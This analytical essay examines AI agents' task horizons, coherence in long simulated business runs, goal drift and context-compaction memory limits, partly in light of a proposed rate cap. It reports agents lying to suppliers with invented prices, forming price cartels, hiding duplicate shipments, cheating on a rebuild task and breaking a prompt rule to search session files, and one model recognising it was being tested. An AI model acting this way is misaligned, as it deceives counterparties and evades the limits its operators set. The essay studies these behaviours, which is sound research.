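Past forecasts of agents' time horizons have been too slow. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and her 80th percentile was around 40 hours. Less than two months later, after the horizon estimate for Opus 4.6, she called her forecasts for software engineering "much too conservative". In April, Lee calculated that models would manage week-long tasks some time in 2027 if horizons kept doubling every six or seven months. According to press reports, the best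 models reached that length in November 2026.

That record doesn't show that the trend will continue. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve, which would reach infinity at a finite date. But it notes that a curve that will eventually level off looks exponential in its early part. Small differences in the early data would lead to very different estimates of the final level, so the horizons measured so far can't settle whether there is a ceiling.

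Testing the forecasts directly will be expensive. METR pays people at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. At the same rate, one attempt at a year-long task would cost $100,000, and METR needs several successful attempts for a good average. Many programmers would also have to leave their jobs to take part. Some forecasters avoid these problems by predicting horizons from other benchmarks. Naam describes a rule of thumb that five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many tests, correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Forecasts that use this rule have to extrapolate both the index and its relationship to the horizon.

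### If training were limited too

Agents' horizons grow because new models are better, not because operators leave agents running longer. A cap on running speed alone would therefore leave the trend in place, apart from any effect on research. Aguirre's proposal also limits the computation used in training, which could slow or stop the trend.

If training compute stopped growing and everything else continued, the doubling time for task length would rise from D to D/(1 − s), where s is the share of doublings that had come from larger training runs. With a 3.6-month doubling time and s at one half, it would rise to 7.2 months, and going from a working week to a year-long task would take 41 months instead of 20. With s at four fifths, the same increase would take eight and a half years.

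Nobody has measured s directly, but some evidence suggests that larger initial training runs were not the main source of growth. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures on how well its models predict text after pretraining, the first stage of training. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Over the same period the horizon rose about a hundredfold, from 3.5 minutes to around six hours. This assumes that GPT-5.2 had half the horizon of Opus 4.6, as Lee reports. Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later stages of training and the shift to models that reason at length.

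The comparison has weaknesses. A change in how the models split text into tokens may distort the measure, and Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact. Two models with similar scores may have used different amounts of computation. The later stages also need computation, which Aguirre's limit would count.

In those later stages, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. Some forecasters think horizons have grown so fast because companies were increasing their spending on reinforcement learning from a small base, and expect growth to slow once that spending takes up a sizable part of the budget. A training limit would bring that slowdown sooner. If reinforcement learning uses 1% of a fixed budget, two tenfold increases would leave nothing for pretraining.

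Better methods could keep task horizons growing even under a fixed limit. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the main result of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026): Anthropic's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in compute did not cause this and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. It saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

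The finding explains the acceleration but not all of the progress. The earlier pace may still have depended on compute growing at its usual rate, which a training limit would end. The public also has to rely heavily on METR's judgment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The two limits could reinforce each other. If 80% of the extra speed comes from AI assistance, removing it would reduce the pace from 1.9 times the old rate to about 1.2 times. A rate cap near human speed would leave the assistance in place but make each assistant much slower. Companies could run more assistants in parallel, which works better for separate experiments than for work in which each result determines the next step.

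Even if horizons stopped growing at 40 hours, agents could still complete much longer projects where people or tests can check the parts. With a Weibull shape of 0.7, an agent with that horizon would finish a five-hour piece 85% of the time. A 2,000-hour project split into 400 of these pieces would take about 470 attempts, or 2,350 hours of work, if every check worked and each retry had the same chance of success as the first attempt.

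## Experiments on keeping a plan and a goal over long runs

METR's tasks end when the agent hands in a result, but a shop owner has to order stock, set prices and pay bills for as long as the business runs. A bad decision in week two can still cost money in week twenty. Several groups have therefore built simulated businesses. Each of these jobs is easy for a language model, so the simulations mainly test whether an agent keeps doing all of them over many simulated months.

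### A vending machine in 2025

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) put language models in charge of a simulated vending machine, with $500 to start and a daily fee of $2. The agent looked up wholesalers on the web and ordered by email. A second model, standing in for a human helper, filled the machine, collected the cash and changed the prices on the agent's instructions. GPT-4o wrote the suppliers' replies and set each product's normal price and sales volume, and how strongly buyers would react to price. Sales also varied with the weekday, season and weather.

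Every action advanced the simulated clock by five minutes to five hours, and the agent could also skip to the next morning. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row. A typical run used about 25 million tokens, but the model's input at each step included only the latest 30,000. The agent had a scratchpad and two databases for keeping older information.

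Backlund and Petersson planned five runs for each model. Net worth in the table is cash plus unsold stock at its wholesale price. The last two columns give averages in simulated days.

| Model | Average net worth | Worst run | Day sales stopped | Day the 30,000 tokens were full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 52 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 | 33 |
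| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 71 | 57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 | 50 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 25 | 111 |

One person, who played for five hours without preparation, reached $844 after 67 simulated days. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on average. In its best run it identified that sales rise at weekends, and in its worst it sold nothing. For every model, sales stopped, on average, before the end of the run.

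The trigger was usually trivial. On the morning of the expected delivery date given in a supplier's email, the agent told its helper to fill the machine, but the goods would not arrive until later that day, so the helper reported an error. Many agents then began a long series of pointless actions instead of trying again in the afternoon. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed, noticed that the $2 fee was still leaving its account and reported this to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and ended up demanding $30,926.50 within one second. An o3-mini agent began typing tool names as ordinary text, which did nothing, and continued for about 1,300 messages.

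Few agents recovered. One agent running on Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote at message 245 that its business had failed. More than 800 messages later it noticed the date on an old email, had the machine filled and started selling again. Its goods had been in storage the whole time, so it lost two fifths of the run to a mistake that checking the inventory would have corrected. The harness did not help, since it sent the same sentence telling the model to continue its mission whenever the model failed to use a tool.

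### Whether a full context window was to blame

Backlund and Petersson concluded that the agents' breakdowns do not stem from memory limits. If full context windows caused the breakdowns, models that filled theirs early should also have stopped selling early, but the correlation between the two times was only 0.167. GPT-4o mini also did worse with a window of 60,000 tokens than with one of 10,000.

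The correlation is weak evidence for that, because it depends on one row. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25 and filled its window on day 111. Its average and worst runs are identical, so the row may come from a single run. The correlation across the other eight models is 0.81. This higher figure does not prove the opposite, because both columns count simulated days, and a model that uses few messages per day will reach both points later.

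Seven of the nine models stopped selling after the window had filled, five of them within 15 days. That pattern fits an agent that does worse once its oldest messages drop out of view. The experiment does count against the narrower idea that models fail because their input keeps growing, since the input stopped growing at 30,000 tokens. The details of some failures are better evidence against memory loss as the cause. An agent that mistakes an expected delivery date for a delivery has misread an email it can still see, so more memory would not have helped it.

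### A simulated year in 2026

Andon Labs, the two researchers' company, has since replaced the test with *Vending-Bench 2*, which keeps the $500 and the daily fee but lasts a full simulated year and scores only the bank balance on the last day. Suppliers may now quote absurd prices or swap the goods, and reliable ones can go out of business. Deliveries run late, and customers demand refunds. The agent has better tools for notes and reminders. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

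The table combines Andon Labs' September 2026 leaderboard with two newer sets of results. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers those three models, with six runs each. The scores for Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 come from *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), which the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 published in mid-November. The last column compares the scores with about $63,000, Andon Labs' estimate of what a strong human strategy could earn, as reported in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

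| Model | Average balance after a year | Share of the estimated human result |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | 26% |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 17% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 15% |

Breakdowns no longer explain the gap at the top of the list. In 2025 all the main models sharply cut their daily tool use after about 120 simulated days. According to Andon Labs, the best models now work at a steady rate through the whole year with no sign of decline. The results also vary less. Andon Labs reports a margin of $1,074 on GPT-6 Astra's average. Even if that is a standard error, single runs would typically differ from the average by only about $2,400, or 15%.

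The gap therefore lies in how much the agents earn each day. Gemini 4 Carbon made about $44 a day, while the estimated human strategy would make about $171. Andon Labs finds that the leading models stand out for buying well, either by bargaining persistently or by looking for better suppliers. Claude Fable 5.2 placed small orders that did not qualify for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and paid 40% more for the same goods. To illustrate with invented prices, if a drink sells for $2.50 and a good buyer pays $1.25 for it, paying 40% more cuts the profit per drink from $1.25 to $0.75.

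Fable was cautious partly because it recognised the test. It recalled from the published paper that each product had a reference price and a fixed sensitivity to price, and it treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap. It was partly right, since the benchmark's public description mentions dishonest suppliers and bankruptcies. Andon Labs thinks this explains only some of the low score, and 新智元 adds that the model also had trouble keeping track of things. A low balance can come from too much caution, poor bargaining or loss of coherence, and the balance alone does not show which. Claude Opus 5.5 earned less than the older Opus 5, which would be odd if the score measured only coherence.

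The human figure is also somewhat uncertain, because it is an estimate of what a good strategy would earn. The one person who played the original game made about $5 a day. That player was new to the game, and the rules have since changed, but the fourfold gap to a skilled human is still based on a calculation of how such a person would play.

*YC-Bench* (2026) puts an agent in charge of a start-up for a simulated year. The agent must choose contracts, manage staff and meet a growing payroll. The paper tests 12 models with three random seeds each (a seed fixes the chance events in a run). Only three models reliably ended with more than the $200,000 they began with. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an average of $1.27 million. Failure to spot clients who were out to exploit the company caused 47% of the bankruptcies. The agents that used their notes most tended to do best. These failures look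 more like poor judgment that compounds than like the meltdowns of 2025.

*AutoVend* (2026), a benchmark for vending operations at several sites, lists similar benchmarks. MerchantBench and StoreBench each simulate one online store, E-Commerce Bench simulates up to four stores that share a warehouse, and RetailBench simulates a supermarket. *AutoVend* notes that with most of them, it is hard to tell from the final result why an agent succeeded or failed.

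### Where long runs go wrong

Testing why agents fail as tasks get longer requires lengthening a task without changing its type. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* for tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They define a task's length as the smallest number of useful actions that would complete it. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200, for instance, has a length of eight, even if an agent takes 50 clicks to do it. Counting only necessary actions matters because repeated failures can turn 20 necessary operations into 80, as Wang and colleagues observe in their separate study of 95 failed runs.

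Wang, Bai and colleagues lengthened tasks either by adding necessary steps in the middle, such as an extra check of file permissions, or by joining several tasks into one. They collected more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4 and had a language model assign the causes of failure. Seven categories were available, and one run could fall into several:

- a change in the surroundings that the agent missed
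- an unclear or misread instruction
- a false assumption
- a planning error
- an earlier mistake that later steps built on
- a limit of the memory system
- a constraint that the agent had seen and then lost

The causes of failure were mixed on short tasks, but planning errors and memory failures became the main causes as the tasks grew longer. The judge's labels seem usable but not exact. On 40 runs that people also labelled, agreement was 0.61 between two human annotators and 0.84 between the judge and the human labels, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

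Agents broke down at very different task lengths in different settings. A simulated robot could be reliable on a single movement and fail completely on a sequence of three, while agents on websites did not break down on sequences of similar length. A limit on coherence measured in steps would therefore need a separate number for each kind of work.

Wang, Bai and colleagues conclude that larger models alone will not be enough and that agents need better methods for planning and memory. Results on Vending-Bench 2 suggest that new models alone can bring large gains. The average for xAI's models rose from $35 with Grok 4.3 to $10,537 with Grok 4.7. The comparison does not show whether size, training or something else made the difference.

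### Early mistakes that grow

Mistakes could be spread evenly over a run, cluster near its start, or lead to further mistakes, and each pattern would have different implications for an agent that runs for years. An even spread gives the constant hazard in Ord's formula. If mistakes cluster near the start, a run that gets through its first days is fairly safe. If one mistake leads to others, how quickly somebody notices the first one matters most.

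In the 95 failed runs, the typical fault entered 18% of the way through. Of these faults, 71 were in the agents' picture of the task, meaning their goals, plans, evidence and notes. Another 11 were in messages and handovers between agents, 10 in the agents' links to their tools, and three elsewhere. In 58 runs the fault arose while the agents were choosing or carrying out an action. People had already marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and in 37 of these Wang and colleagues found an earlier fault that led up to it. They also cite a study of 1,794 runs by coding agents in which the first error usually came early and its symptoms much later.

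A short calculation shows how far this departs from an even spread. Let each part of a run carry the same risk of a fatal fault, and let a be the number of such faults one would expect over the full run. Among the runs that fail, half have their first fault before the fraction x of the run at which

(1 − e^(−ax)) / (1 − e^(−a)) = 1/2

When failures are rare, x is close to one half. For x to be 0.18, a must be about 3.7, which means only 2% to 3% of runs would succeed. If the agents in the study succeeded more often than that on such tasks, the risk in the average run was higher at the start.

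That still does not prove that any single run becomes safer as it goes on. A mix of hard and easy tasks, the problem Zhao found in METR's data, could produce the same early median. Also, half of the runs from the larger group of systems had nine steps or fewer, so "early" often means the second step.

The third pattern has the most direct support. In the vending runs, one misread date led to a failed restocking, which led the agent to theorize about theft or closure and then send weeks of emails. The two other findings fit this pattern, since a flawed plan and a lost constraint both keep causing errors after they arise. If the damage grows with the number of steps taken since the first mistake, an agent's slowness helps its operator somewhat, because a person who checks once a day will catch the mistake after far fewer steps than with a fast agent.

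### Whether agents keep the goal they were given

An agent can also keep working competently while its goal changes. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested this by stating a goal in the system prompt, the standing instructions sent to a model with every call, and then placing the agent in an environment that pushed it towards a competing goal. The best agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a supporting harness, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but all the models drifted to some degree. Drift was associated with a growing tendency to continue patterns in the earlier text as the context filled.

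That mechanism suggests that an agent's own past behaviour, once there is enough of it, can matter more than its instructions. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) followed this up with newer models, which mostly resisted pressure when they started fresh. But when given a record in which a weaker agent had already drifted, many continued in the same direction. Of the models tested, only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. This is a problem for the idea that a fresh agent can take over whenever an old one drifts, because the usual handover includes a record of what the old agent did.

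Both experiments are short compared with a long project. A run of 100,000 tokens is 1/250 the length of a run in the original Vending-Bench. The experiments also apply deliberate pressure, so they show that drift can happen and what encourages it, but they don't measure the rate of drift per million tokens of ordinary work.

Vending-Bench 2 has longer runs, but its agents have one stated goal, to end the year with as much money as possible. In September 2026 Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 all deceived suppliers to get better prices. The company counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window or the model's reasoning showed that it had made the number up. Opus 5.5, for instance, multiplied prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its former distributor had charged those lower prices.

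The agents had kept their goal and ignored limits that nobody had written into it. The timing counts against drift as an explanation, since Opus 5.5 invented a competing quote on day 6 of one year-long run. Opus 5.5 was also consistent in not fixing prices. In a version of the game where several agents compete at one location, it considered agreeing on prices with its rivals about thirty times and never did so, while Opus 5 had joined or proposed a cartel in all six of its games.

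Good notes keep an agent from forgetting, but they can also make a single bad decision permanent. Grok 4.7, for example, wrote a policy into its notes of hiding duplicate shipments from suppliers who had sent goods twice. A later call that reads the notes gets the rule without the circumstances in which the model adopted it.

### Random errors and steady ones

Whether long runs end in confusion or in a wrong goal is also the subject of Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They ran models repeatedly on the same task and split the error into two parts. Bias is the part that stays the same from run to run. Variance is the part that differs. They call the share of the error that comes from variance incoherence:

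incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

If the correct answer to a question is 10, a model that always answers 14 has a squared error of 16, all of it bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half has the same average squared error, but its answers average 10, so all of the error is variance and its incoherence is 1. Across the tasks and leading models studied, the longer a model reasoned or acted, the more incoherent its failures became. Larger models were not reliably more coherent, and in several settings they were less so.

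If that holds over months, a failing agent would be more likely to act erratically than to pursue some other goal persistently. Two things weaken this inference. The measure compares final results across runs, so it can't distinguish an agent that acts erratically from one that settles on a different wrong goal in each run and sticks to it. Also, random errors partly cancel over many steps, so a small steady error can eventually outgrow them, even if most of the error in any single step is random. If each step has an independent random error of size 1, the total after n steps is typically about √n, while a steady error of 0.1 per step adds up to 0.1n. Both totals are about 10 after 100 steps, but after 10,000 steps the random errors total about 100 and the steady ones 1,000.

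### Why breakdown limits total work and drift does not

Chen and colleagues define coherence as acting consistently with one evolving picture of the goal and the plan, and they count silent drift, forgotten commitments and contradictions as failures of coherence. Grouping these failures makes sense for judging an agent's reliability, but they have to be separated when studying a limit on total work because they have opposite effects.

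Suppose an agent working at human speed loses coherence 1,000 hours into a year-long run of 8,760 hours. If it breaks down like the 2025 shopkeepers, it does only 1,000 hours of work that year, even if it keeps sending messages. If its goal drifts instead, its operator still gets only 1,000 hours of the work it ordered, but the agent spends the other 7,760 hours working on something else. It can still use the notes, money and access it built up earlier.

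The argument for a coherence ceiling assumes that an agent's work stops or comes to nothing once it loses coherence. Breakdown fits that assumption, but drift doesn't, because a drifting agent keeps getting work done. Although both make an agent unreliable, only breakdown could keep a capped agent harmless, and breakdown has become rarer among the top-scoring models on Vending-Bench. No experiment of similar length shows whether drift has become rarer too.

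The two can also look alike for a while. Claude 3.5 Haiku, with its daily legal threats, was busy and single-minded, but it had abandoned selling drinks. It stayed harmless because it pursued its new aim so badly. A more capable model with an equally mistaken belief might pursue such an aim well.

### Simulated months in a few real hours

All of these runs are short in real time. Most of Backlund and Petersson's took 5 to 10 hours, and o3-mini, the model that lasted longest, reached 222 simulated days. The simulated clock moves only when the agent acts, so at a tenth of the speed the same run would take 50 to 100 hours, and the agent would see exactly the same emails, sales and deliveries. Like METR's tests, these runs therefore measure the risk that comes from doing the work and almost none of the risk that comes from real time passing.

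The simulation includes some of what a slow agent would face. It spreads a year over 3,000 to 6,000 messages, so one and a half to three hours pass in the shop per message, long enough for a supplier to fail or a delivery to go missing between decisions. The leading models cope with that. But a run takes only hours of real time, so the software the models run on, their passwords and the models themselves stay the same.

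The runs also give a rough idea of how fast an agent must be to run such a business. Andon Labs puts a simulated year at 60 to 100 million output tokens. At seven tokens a second, the speed Aguirre equates with human thought, an agent would produce them in 99 to 165 days, so it could run the shop in real time and be idle for more than half the year. At a tenth of that speed, it would need 2.7 to 4.5 years. Even if it never lost track of anything, it would have to make its decisions with far fewer tokens or let the shop fall behind.

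## Experiments on context limits and persistent memory

Some of the simulated shopkeepers broke down while the information they needed was still in their context window. An agent that works for months has the further problem that most of its history is outside the window, because a language model keeps nothing from one call to the next.

In each call, a model computes its reply from the text in its context window and its weights, the billions of numbers that training sets and ordinary use leaves unchanged. Providers often store part of this computation to avoid processing the same text twice, but the stored results add no information to the text. The same model with the same text will therefore do equally well whether the harness waits a second or a year before the next call.

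Forgetting therefore depends on how much text an agent has processed. At seven tokens a second, about human speed, an agent writes a million tokens in about 40 hours, enough to fill the context window of a model such as Claude Opus 4.6. At a tenth of that speed, it takes about 17 days. The window fills sooner than this because it also holds the text the agent reads.

### Performance as the window fills

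A model can have a fact in its context window and still fail to use it. In 2025 the database company Chroma tested 18 models on inputs of increasing length, and *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) reports that all of them did worse as the input grew. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 29% of a set of software problems when the input was 32,000 tokens long and 3% when it was 256,000.

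Facts that change partway through a history are especially hard for models to track. *MoM* (2026) describes a test in which later statements replace earlier ones. When the model read the whole history, it answered 32% of simple questions correctly at 6,000 tokens, 31% at 64,000 and none at 262,000.

The decline varies between models. In *FronTalk* (2026), which tests models on building web pages over a long conversation, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 got much worse in later turns, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro held up fairly well. Even these two often forgot earlier requests, so handling long inputs well doesn't guarantee a good memory.

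Newer models appear to cope better with context limits. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, gave agents three kinds of long task: replicating machine-learning papers, rebuilding existing programs from scratch and improving small language models by further training. They varied how much text could build up before the harness compacted it, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. This threshold did not measurably affect the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, whose windows hold about a million tokens.

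A higher threshold means a fuller window but fewer compactions, so two effects could be cancelling out in that experiment. It also never filled more than 38% of these two models' windows. *The Root Theorem of Context Engineering* (2026) estimates that models of this class lose 1% to 2% in quality per 100,000 tokens, with a sudden collapse at some point. It bases this estimate on about 60 working sessions, and nobody has checked it independently.

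Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tried to separate the effect of text length from the effect of the number of steps. Models carried out up to 32 operations, such as updating account balances. They received either one instruction per turn with the full history, one per turn with a shortened history, or all the instructions at once. Success fell fastest with the shortened history and about equally fast in the other two conditions. Mittal concludes that models fail because they must carry out many dependent steps, and that trimming the context makes them fail more.

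The tasks were artificial and the models small or old, and 32 short operations probably never produced enough text for a full context window to matter. Some of the projections also don't follow from the stated formula. Mittal's average reliability of 0.61 per step gives a 2% chance of completing eight steps, not the reported 42%. But under either explanation the decline depends on the amount of work, so a rate cap would only postpone it.

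### What repeated summarising loses

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex compact their history automatically. When the context window is nearly full, usually at 90% to 95%, the harness prompts the model to summarise its progress. The harness then deletes the history and starts a new window with the standing instructions and the summary.

A summary can't preserve everything, and the reason is simple. There are far more possible histories than possible short summaries, so two different histories H₁ and H₂ can end up with the same one:

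C(H₁) = C(H₂)

A summary can't answer a later question that depends on a detail it left out. *KVMem* (2026) concludes that compaction is safe only if what will matter later is already known when the summary is written. Suppose a test run produces 300 lines of output, which are summarised as "passed with minor warnings". If one of those warnings would explain a crash two weeks later, the agent has to run the test again to see it. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) notes that exact numbers and exceptions to general rules tend to disappear first.

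The loss grows when an agent summarises its own summaries. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) reports an experiment in which an agent read a long document in parts and had to remember twelve facts from it. With repeated summaries, it recalled between 33% and 56% of the facts, and did worst when it summarised most often. When it could search an archive of the original text, it recalled about 95% however often it summarised.

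*Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) describes a harsher test, in which the agent saw ten facts once, in a file that the experimenters then deleted. Of 108 later summaries, 106 contained none of the facts and the other two contained all ten. A second version of the agent had a memory system that put all ten back into the context window after every compaction. Near the end, the agent searched the harness's saved session files and copied out what it found, breaking a rule repeated in every prompt.

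Agents seem to lose rules more easily than progress when their context is compacted. In the program-rebuilding task of Salle and colleagues, the instructions told the agent not to copy the original program, not to use the internet, and to write an original implementation. These three rules appeared only in the first message, so after a compaction the agent still had them only if its summary repeated them. On average, the first summary lacked 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the summary prompt asked for constraints that should persist.

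About 36% of the rules were left after ten compactions. If every compaction had removed the same share of the remaining rules as the first one, fewer than 3% would have been left. The explanation may be the same as for the success curves that Zhao studied, where averaging over unlike cases hides what happens in each. The models differed greatly here, with summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 missing 0.51 rules on average and those by GPT-5.3-Codex missing 2.73.

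Salle and colleagues found a similar pattern in 44 real conversations between programmers and coding agents. The users had stated 269 requirements before a compaction, and 19% of them were missing from the summary that followed. The share depended on the kind of requirement:

| Kind of requirement | Missing from the next summary |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What not to do or touch | 36.8% |

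An agent can tell from its own files what it is building, but a prohibition often exists only in the conversation. This explains how the agents' scores could stay level even as they lost the rules. The cheating that Salle and colleagues observed began before the first compaction, so they did not find that losing a rule made agents start to cheat. Still, an agent that keeps its task but loses its restrictions will keep working, as an agent whose goal has drifted would.

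A long run would involve far more compactions than anyone has tested. At seven tokens a second, an agent writes about 221 million tokens a year. If it compacted every 160,000 tokens, it would do so about 1,400 times a year. The OpenAI models in these experiments compacted 15 to 28 times per run. The harness can easily preserve the rules by resending the original instructions with every call, but details that nobody recognised as important are harder to preserve.

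The effects of compaction also vary between agents. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 on replicating papers when it compacted at 160,000 tokens, and about 0.60 at 260,000 or more. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) reports that compaction raised GPT-5.4's score on a data-analysis benchmark by 6.4 points. But among agents that tended to give up early, the share of runs stuck in long repetitive loops rose from 11% to 23%, and runs with compaction made 1.7 to 3.1 times as many calls. Under a rate cap, those extra calls would slow the agent down.

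### Ways to store what the window cannot hold

Every memory design has to determine what the system writes down and how it returns the relevant part to the context window. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "accessed" context, which is in the window, from "accessible" context, which the agent can look up and which can be many times larger.

The simplest design is a folder of notes. It needs no special software, but the agent has to judge what will matter later as it writes them, just as it does when it summarises. An agent's unfinished work can also serve as notes. Someone who takes over a half-finished program can learn much of its state by reading the code and running its tests.

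With retrieval, the harness cuts past text into pieces and stores them in a database. Before each model call, it looks for the pieces closest in wording or meaning to the current situation and copies perhaps the best ten into the context window. Similar text is not always relevant, so an agent booking a flight may receive the steps for booking a hotel.

A structured memory bank sorts its entries, for example into facts about the task and records of what the agent has tried. The agent or another model can update or delete these entries. If an update turns out to be wrong, deleting the old entry can make the original information unrecoverable. In another experiment in *MoM*, a system received a false correction and later learned that it was false, without being told the original value. The system always recovered the value if it had kept the old entry, and never did if it had overwritten it.

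Some systems combine several designs. Simen Svale, of the software company Sanity, describes one that keeps every message in a searchable store. When the context window is about 60% full, a background process replaces each older stretch of work with a one-line account of what happened and a list of facts worth keeping. He says the first agent to use it exchanged over 7,400 messages in six days and stayed coherent, but he gives no benchmark results, and his company makes the software.

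### Searching a complete log

In PRO-LONG, the harness adds the agent's plan, the action and the result to a log file after every action and never shortens the file, so the agent doesn't have to decide what to save. To find past information, the agent uses ordinary text search or writes a short Python program to analyse the log.

Fox and colleagues tested this on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. The score for each level is the ratio of a good human player's action count to the agent's, squared and capped at 1.15. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human therefore scores 0.25 on that level, and an agent that never finishes it scores zero.

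With GPT-5.5, the log raised the average score over the 25 public games from 24.0% to 41.2%. Across the models tested, the gain averaged 18 points. The log helped little in games where the current screen shows everything a player needs. In a maze game where the agent moves two blocks at once, the log raised the score from 34.2% to 100% in all five runs. The agent used its record of past moves to write a simulator of the game, then searched the simulator for a route of more than 50 moves.

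The agent's tools made a large difference to how useful the log was:

| What GPT-5.5 could do | Score |
|---|---|
| Read the log | 23.1% |
| Also search it for text patterns | 27.2% |
| Also write and run Python programs | 38.3% |
| Also write and edit files | 41.2% |
| All of these tools, but no log | 24.0% |

An agent that had a complete record but could only read it did no better than an agent with all the tools and no record. Some of the gain from Python may come from better reasoning about the games rather than better recall, since the agent with no record also used Python heavily.

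When the context was compacted at 64,000 tokens instead of 244,000, the agent with the log scored 44.3%, slightly more than before but within the margin of error, while the agent without it got steadily worse. One game produced a log of more than 320,000 lines. These results are good evidence that a growing history need not eventually overwhelm an agent, at least for histories of this size and for events that software can record exactly.

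Salle and colleagues had found almost no benefit from a similar measure. They saved the full history to a file before each compaction, and on a paper-replication task this did not change the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 but lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's score from 0.38 to about 0.24. The two results are compatible because nearly everything the agent needed in the replication task was already in its own files, whereas the past moves of a puzzle game are only in the log. Agents may also need clear instructions to search an archive, and PRO-LONG's prompt and log format were designed for such searches.

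### Reminders from a second model

Stored information doesn't help an agent that doesn't think to look it up. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem at Meta in *Remember When It Matters* and named it "behavioral state decay". An agent notes a requirement early on and later violates it while repairing something else, or sees a command fail and tries nearly the same command again. The information may still be in its context window, but it no longer affects what the agent does.

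Their remedy is a second model, a memory agent that monitors the working agent. At each step, it receives the task, the last eight messages and a memory bank. It updates the bank, which contains stable facts, records of past attempts, and a private summary of progress that is never shown to the working agent. It then either writes a short reminder for the working agent's next call or sends nothing. In one test conversation, a customer claimed to have Gold status with an airline, although the records showed an ordinary member. Without the memory agent, the working agent paid compensation because of the claim. With it, the working agent received a reminder to rely on the records.

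Claude Opus 4.6 was the memory agent in all the main tests. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate from 37.6% to 45.9% (from 32 to 39 of 85 tasks). When Opus 4.6 also did the tasks itself, the rate rose from 43.5% to 45.9%, a gain of two tasks that could easily be chance, since each task was attempted only once.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. They used Sonnet 4.5 as the working agent and ran the tests on τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company.

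| Version | Success over all 278 conversations | Average of the three businesses |
|---|---|---|
| No memory system | 55.0% | 57.5% |
| Memory bank, with reminders only when useful | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| Whole memory bank shown at every step | 58.6% | 61.5% |
| Memory bank, with a reminder at every step | 61.5% | 63.5% |
| Reminders without a memory bank | 60.8% | 61.0% |
| Mem0, a general retrieval system | 60.8% | 62.1% |

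They conclude that selective reminders work best, but the evidence for this is weak. Over all conversations, the results for selective reminders, constant reminders, reminders without a bank and Mem0 differ by about one conversation. The selective version leads in the last column mostly because of the airline results, which cover only 50 conversations. The results do support the broader claim that some form of reminder helps a weaker model.

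The gain also requires more computation. Opus has to run alongside every step of the working agent, and if each of its calls were as large as the agent's own, an agent at a rate cap would work at half speed. Wu, Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, for the job. Before training, its help made the working agent slightly worse. After training, its help raised the success rate of a larger Qwen model on Terminal-Bench from 37.6% to 41.1%, a gain of three tasks.

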